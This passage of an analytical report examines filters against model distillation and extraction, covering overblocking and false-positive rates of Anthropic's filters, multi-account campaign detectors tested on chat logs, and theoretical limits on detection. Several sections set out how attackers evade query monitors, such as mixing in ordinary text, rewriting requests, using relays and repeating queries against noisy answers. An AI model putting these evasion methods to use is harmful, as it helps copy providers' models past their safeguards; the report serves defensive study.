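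### Complaints about other filters

Some of the most detailed evidence of overblocking at Anthropic comes from its biology and cybersecurity filters, so it should not count against the distillation filter. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 also fell back on about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

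Anthropic designed those filters to be broad. It tells cybersecurity users to expect frequent fallbacks and advises against using the model for professional biology research. A distillation filter targets something else, and these tests don't measure how often it is wrong.

The tests still show how an average can hide large differences between subjects. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filters would have made the model close to unusable for a scientist asking such questions, though a customer with mixed work would barely have noticed them.

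The biology filter also shows that a low false-positive rate may do little to protect small groups of users. Anthropic now bills for early refusals from this filter, which, according to KultureGeek, means it claims an error rate below 0.1%. Anthropic updated the filter in August, so it may well be more accurate than the one Vals AI tested. But a filter could block every biology researcher and still meet that standard. If biology research made up 0.05% of legitimate requests, and the filter blocked all of it but no other legitimate requests, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%. The rate would be even lower if the provider considered those blocks intentional and didn't count them. A distillation filter could similarly block the few people who study how models reason and still have a low false-positive rate.

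### What a provider should publish

A useful published figure would start with results on real traffic, since laboratory tests mostly use simplified substitutes for customers. Anthropic did this in 2025 for another filter, a set of classifiers designed to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety rules. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports "an absolute 0.38% increase in production-traffic refusals", or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. This figure includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. However, the provider can calculate it by running the same traffic with and without the filter, without having to decide which users were legitimate.

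The provider should then give the false-alarm rate per request, state its denominator, and explain how it identified legitimate requests. It should report correct flags on informative queries separately from errors, because customers can expect a better classifier to fix only the errors. It should also report the rate per account and the share of legitimate accounts that lose more than some threshold, such as 1%, of their requests. That share would include the ten users in the earlier example, whose losses are hard to see in the average.

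Measuring the false-alarm rate separately for each group of users may take more data than a provider expects. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 0.1%, the provider needs about 3,000 independent legitimate requests from that group with no false alarms. Requests from the same account are not independent, so 3,000 from one university would be weak evidence about universities in general. A provider might start with the groups most likely to trigger false alarms, such as auditors, researchers, new accounts and people writing in less common languages.

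Publishing group rates could lead attackers to pose as members of whichever group the filter flags least. They have already used educational and start-up accounts this way. But a provider can publish how often the filter is wrong about each group without revealing its thresholds or signals. If the risk is still too high, the provider can give the detailed figures to an outside auditor and publish only the largest gap between groups.

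A provider should also publish how long appeals take and how many succeed. Anthropic asks users whose legitimate work keeps triggering its filters to send feedback, which it says helps it narrow the filters, but it doesn't say how soon it will reply. Cybersecurity users with a defensive purpose can apply for a verification programme covering Opus models, but Anthropic's help page offers no equivalent for people blocked by the distillation filter. If 100 legitimate accounts lose access and each waits ten days for a decision, they lose 1,000 days of service in total, compared with 200 if each decision takes two days. The share of appeals that succeed would also give outsiders a rough check on the provider's own error rate, although users who never learn why their answers changed can't appeal.

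## Testing the filter against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against replayed attacks but fail once attackers learn how it works, as one version of ModelGuard did. *Model Privacy* (2025) argues that work on model stealing often lacks both a theoretical foundation and standard evaluation criteria, so providers have to check how each test was done before relying on its result.

### What a sound test needs

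A filter should be tested against attackers who know how it works. Yao and colleagues tested their image detector against two such attackers. One mixed in dummy queries that were useless for training the copy but made the account's traffic look normal. The other used a publicly available encoder to make each query's features look more ordinary. Yao and colleagues also considered attackers who split their queries among several accounts, and they claim over 91% accuracy in identifying accounts that work together. Their method depends on those accounts choosing queries in similar ways.

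The legitimate traffic in these tests should come from real users. The MMD detector of Liu and colleagues flagged only 0.3% of legitimate windows in its original test. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran a version of the detector on weekly logs of real chatbot conversations. The threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms, but the detector gave 11.6% because both the number of users and their topics changed from week to week.

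The provider should fix the thresholds before the test. Choosing a threshold after seeing the attack traffic shows how well a score could separate attackers from legitimate users, but no provider can set one that way in practice. The test should also use new traffic, because a designer who keeps adjusting a detector on the same weeks of traffic will partly fit it to chance patterns in those weeks. One of Khilar's detectors caught about 40% of disguised campaigns in the weeks used to design it and none in later weeks.

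The number of independent observations matters too. If a detector raises no false alarms in 960 independent windows, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the windows come from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share users and topics, the safe upper limit is about 12%.

Finally, the test should measure how good a copy the attacker gets, even when the filter catches them. An alarm may come too late, as PRADA's did for the digit classifier, and an attacker who escapes the filter may still learn little.

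### What ordinary answers give away

The attackers in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* begin with ordinary queries. Each attacker has a random, unlabeled part of the target's training data, sends these examples to the target, and trains a copy on the answers. The main tests used the CIFAR-10 photographs and MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Share of the training data the attacker has | Accuracy of the photograph copy | Accuracy of the sentence copy |
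|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| The target itself | 95.5% | 83.6% |

The researchers then compared copies trained on the target's probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the true labels from the original data sets. The target's labels worked about as well as the true ones. Its probabilities improved accuracy by about four points when the attacker had little data, but this advantage disappeared when the attacker had more.

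An attacker who could learn as much from true labels as from the target's answers is using the target mainly as a substitute for paid human labellers. The target is then the "labelling oracle" of the title. Its answers give each example's class but reveal little else about the target's decision boundary.

Extra queries from other sources helped little when attackers already had half of the training data, raising accuracy by at most 1.4 points for photographs and 0.6 points for sentences. Attackers with less data gained more, especially from a closely related set of photographs or from 20 million computer-generated images. In tests on three other image collections, how attackers chose queries also mattered less than how much ordinary data they had.

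A boundary filter therefore prevents little when an attacker has plenty of ordinary examples. Suppose an attacker has 25,000 of them and the filter refuses the 5% closest to the boundary. The attacker still gets 23,750 labels. At the paper's price of four cents per human label, having people label the other 1,250 would cost $50. Legitimate users with similar queries would also have 5% of them refused.

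The filter is more useful against attackers who lack ordinary data, since they depend on artificial or unrelated queries. It may also help against attackers who want a copy that matches the model's predictions, including its mistakes. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* leaves this open because it measures only how accurate the copies are. But an attacker who wants expensive expert labels still gets most of them.

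These attackers had unusually good data because their examples came from the target's own training set. The result also comes from tests on classifiers, and a class label provides far less information for training a copy than a language model's worked solution can.

### A test of false answers to uncertain queries

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* also tests a rule similar to a boundary filter. When the target's confidence in its most likely class is below a threshold, the service returns a false answer that looks real. This is meant to stop queries unlike the training data from revealing how the target treats ordinary inputs.

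The rule removed most of the benefit of the extra photograph queries and sometimes left the copy worse than if the attacker had not sent them. It worked less well for sentences because the target often made high-confidence predictions on Wikipedia text and even on random strings of real words, so many of those queries still got genuine answers.

Ordinary inputs also fell below the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Ordinary photographs given false answers | Accuracy on photographs | Ordinary sentence pairs given false answers | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
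|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 9.1% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 71.1% | 49.6% |

At the 75% threshold, the service replaced 7.4% of its answers about photographs and its accuracy fell by 4.1 points, so more than half of the replaced answers had been right. This version first lowers the target's confidence in all its answers to catch more of the unusual queries. Without that step, a 95% threshold affected 6.5% of ordinary photographs and left accuracy at 92.0%, but it would let more of the unusual queries through.

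The researchers present this rule as a way to test attacks and say it should not count as a defence. It still shows that such a filter can reduce what an attacker learns from unrelated queries, but cannot spoil the answers to an attacker's ordinary queries without spoiling the same answers for everyone else.

### Fifty accounts in real chat traffic

An attacker with many accounts can keep each account's traffic at an ordinary level. Khilar studied whether a provider could still detect the attack from the requests alone, once the attacker had removed any clues from payments, devices or internet addresses.

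The traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with each anonymised IP address treated as one account. Khilar designed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of traffic that Khilar had not used in any design choice.

Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, in line with ordinary accounts.

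The best detector works in four steps:

1. From the embeddings of an account's requests, the detector summarises the account's week as a vector y. This records how the account's topics differ from those in the previous four weeks of traffic.
2. After subtracting the week's average, the detector compares every pair of accounts a and b:

   agreement(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖).

Comparing two accounts gives 1 if they depart from normal traffic in exactly the same direction. The method then picks out the group of accounts whose departures are most alike. The group scores high if its requests concentrate on a broad topic without being near-duplicates. The method raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

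Dividing the product of two accounts' vectors by the vectors' lengths helps against campaigns that mix in ordinary text. Suppose two accounts both lean towards mathematics by 4 units, so the product is 16 and the agreement, after dividing, is 1. If half of their requests become ordinary, each leans by 2 units and the product falls to 4, but the agreement is still 1. In practice, the ordinary text also shifts each account's vector in different directions, so the agreement falls somewhat.

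Khilar calls this method "hollowed selection" because it ignores each account's agreement with itself. The table compares it with a plain version that does not divide by the lengths and with a version that scores up to 20 groups. For each detector, the table shows the share of tests on the 17 later weeks that raised an alarm. For campaigns and benchmark runs, an alarm counted only if the same traffic without the campaign or run did not trigger one.

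| Traffic added | Plain version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half mathematics problems, half ordinary text | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' messages, weighted towards mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

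All three detectors caught most of the undisguised campaigns. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none when Khilar tested them on the earlier weeks. Only hollowed selection caught the campaigns that mixed in ordinary text. It caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the campaign's requests, the sentence encoder and how many of the week's accounts the detector covered.

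### What the attackers gained

Khilar then trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved only 3.5% of them.

| Campaign of 3,000 requests | Detectors that caught it reliably | Gain in accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | All three | 10.4 points | 100% |
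| Half mathematics problems, half ordinary text | Hollowed selection only | 7.6 points | 73% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | None | 4.4 points | 42% |
| Real users' messages, weighted towards mathematics | None | 2.2 points | 21% |

Campaigns that escaped every detector lost at least 58% of the gain. The attackers ran short of requests that were both useful for training and similar to what real users send. Of 5,000 rewritten problems, only 395 passed as messages from real users.

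This is encouraging for providers, but it comes from one small copied model, two training runs and 400 test problems. On a test that size, a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. The training answers came from existing data sets and logs, not from a live target. A small language model did the rewriting, and a more capable one might produce many more convincing requests.

Escaping detection did not reduce the attacker's gains when the attacker's model already had most of the skill. A different small model gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics requests, and 900 requests produced no further gain. It gained as much when half of the requests were ordinary text. It probably only needed to learn the expected answer format, so a filter that forced the attacker to send fewer useful requests would have made little difference.

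An attacker can get much of the benefit before even a prompt alarm. The simple weekly rule typically raised an alarm in the first week of the undisguised mathematics campaign, but by then the campaign had made 1,640 requests and gained 8.8 points, compared with 15.9 points for a campaign of 10,000 requests. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took three weeks to detect the undisguised campaign, which by then had gained 12.7 points. However, on the later weeks, the simple weekly rule raised at least one false alarm in about a quarter of 16-week runs without a campaign.

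### Limits of the test

The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. In a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined useful detection with few false alarms.

In simulated populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the campaign's accounts would still have scored above the threshold as a group, but the plain version failed because it picked out other accounts. This suggests that request monitoring works better once a provider has other evidence. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, the comparison of directions recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, although this test used thresholds set with hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

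The detectors caught a campaign that grew gradually much less often than one that started suddenly. Hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% of weeks, and the other two detectors' rates fell to 2% or less. The detectors learn what is normal from past weeks, so once more than 1% of those weeks' scores include the campaign, it begins to set the threshold. Keeping an older, fixed sample of traffic helped the plain version somewhat but raised its false-alarm rate to 5.2%.

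### Benchmark runs look like distillation

The clearest evidence that the detectors can harm legitimate users comes from benchmark runs, which send a model a fixed set of test questions to measure its performance. When ten accounts shared a run of school mathematics questions, each detector flagged the run about as often as it flagged distillation.

The detectors flag groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic few other users ask about. They do not detect whether requests are machine-written or intended to copy the model. On data from the earlier weeks, the plain version caught campaigns of human-written questions more often than campaigns of generated ones. Benchmark runs that covered many subjects triggered it in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

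The 2% false-alarm rate therefore applies to traffic like WildChat's, which comes from people chatting with a bot. A service for software developers would probably see many more benchmark runs. If customers ran a benchmark from ten accounts in a fifth of weeks, hollowed selection would raise false alarms in at least about a fifth of weeks. Khilar recommends that a person review every alarm before the provider acts on it.

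### A limit on detection

No detector can separate an attacker from a legitimate user who sends exactly the same kind of traffic. Khilar turns this into a bound. Let π be the chance that, in a given week, a group of legitimate accounts behaves just as the campaign would. A detector that sees only requests must flag both at the same rate, d. Its weekly false-alarm rate α is then at least πd, so

d ≤ α / π.

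If such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. To catch it in 90% of weeks, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 9% of weeks. Better encoders or more computing power cannot change these limits. If the group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, this bound no longer limits detection at the 1% false-alarm rate.

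The same reasoning applies to single accounts. If 0.5% of legitimate accounts belong to auditors who query exactly as an attacker does, a filter that flags 0.1% of legitimate accounts can catch at most 20% of those attackers, because it flags the auditors at the same rate.

The bound assumes an exact match. When a campaign only partly resembles legitimate traffic, a provider can collect evidence over several weeks. The average time to detection is roughly

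ln(1/α) / D weeks,

where D measures how much the campaign changes the distribution of weekly scores. With α at 1%, detection takes about 10 weeks if D is 0.46 and 20 weeks if D is 0.23. Closer imitation therefore buys the attacker time, and hides the campaign completely only when D reaches zero.

Khilar also estimates how many useful requests an attacker could hide from an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. If ordinary users send useful requests a share p of the time, then over n requests the attacker can add about

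√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

In WildChat, the useful kind of mathematics request made up 1.48% of messages. At 1,640 requests a week for 12 weeks, ordinary users would send about 291 of them, and the attacker could add only about 51 more without being detected. A real monitor has to find the accounts first, so the attacker could add more than that.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues derive similar upper limits for defences that keep a history of queries. They study attackers who search for inputs that fool a model, not attackers who copy it.

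Relays, the proxy services that resell access to a model, may come close to an exact match in practice because they pass on real users' requests. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A relay could still be detectable if it mixed several people's conversations in one account or forwarded only certain kinds of request. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

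### Karchmer's theorem

An attacker might also disguise their queries as ordinary ones. In 2023, Karchmer proved that for some models no efficient filter can stop this attack, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

The theorem covers observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if legitimate clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reconstruct the model. Karchmer showed that an efficient defence with even a basic form of completeness cannot be sound when the target model is equivalent to a decision tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

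The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. A solver tries to recover a secret string of, say, 500 zeros and ones from many clues. Each clue names some positions in the string and says whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If every clue were true, ordinary algebra would recover the string from little more than 500 of them. If one clue in ten is false, nobody knows a fast method. The theorem needs a strong version of the assumption, in which the problem stays hard even for a solver with a very large, though less than exponential, amount of time.

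The attack uses covert learning, an earlier technique that lets someone learn from queries without an observer discovering what they are learning. To tell the attacker's queries from ordinary ones, the filter would have to solve a problem that is assumed to be too hard. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and does not need to know how the filter works.

The theorem covers only some models and some kinds of traffic. Karchmer extended the technique to a wider range of query distributions in which the features vary independently, but only for models that depend on very few features, where that number grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. Pixels in a photograph and words in a chat message do not vary independently. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for efficient observational filters, but it does not prove that a filter on a large language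 model will fail.

It also leaves room for defences that do more than observe. Khilar simulated a defence in which the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that moved its work within the next week, as long as some of the campaign's accounts had escaped the first flag. But in 82% to 98% of runs, it also flagged a legitimate team that shared a queue of work. The simulated test took 12 weeks, and a real one would slow any legitimate user in the group.

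### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a filter does not have to stop every attacker, as long as it makes copying more expensive than alternatives such as building a model independently or paying people to label the data.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* compares the cost of querying a model with the cost of human labeling for CIFAR-10, where labeling all 60,000 images would cost about $2,400. An attacker who needs 20 million generated queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012. One who needs answers for 3,000 ordinary images could pay up to $0.80 each. Even a small charge would deter the first attacker but not the second. The comparison changes where data is expensive to collect, as in medicine.

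In some tests, evading detection made attacks substantially harder or less effective. Khilar reports that attackers needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to evade SEAT, which detects near-duplicate images. For the MMD detector, choosing requests to avoid detection cut the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Needing more accounts also makes account checks more effective, since an attacker who needs 16 times as many accounts has to pass 16 times as many checks.

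A well-funded attacker can pay other costs more easily. When the attacker mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the copied model learned nothing from it, so the attacker needed about twice as many requests for the same result. At an illustrative price of one cent per exchange, doubling a campaign of 16 million exchanges would add $160,000. That could stop a student or a small company, but it is little compared with the cost of developing a leading language model.

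Random errors in the answers may not make extraction expensive enough either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, for two-class models, an attacker can overcome randomised answers with only a logarithmic increase in the number of queries. Suppose a defence flips each label with 20% probability, independently for every query, including repeats. An attacker who needs 1,000 correct answers can send each query 55 times and take the majority, which gives at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 are right. For 10,000 correct answers, 68 repeats of each query are enough. Even so, 55 times as many queries could be too expensive if the provider charges enough for each one. Repeating a query also doesn't help if the defence gives the same wrong answer every time.

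The argument that filtering raises attackers' costs is strongest when attackers lack something they cannot easily buy, such as realistic requests or ordinary images. It is weaker when they can pay for more queries, and weakest for relays, because their customers supply realistic requests and pay for the service.
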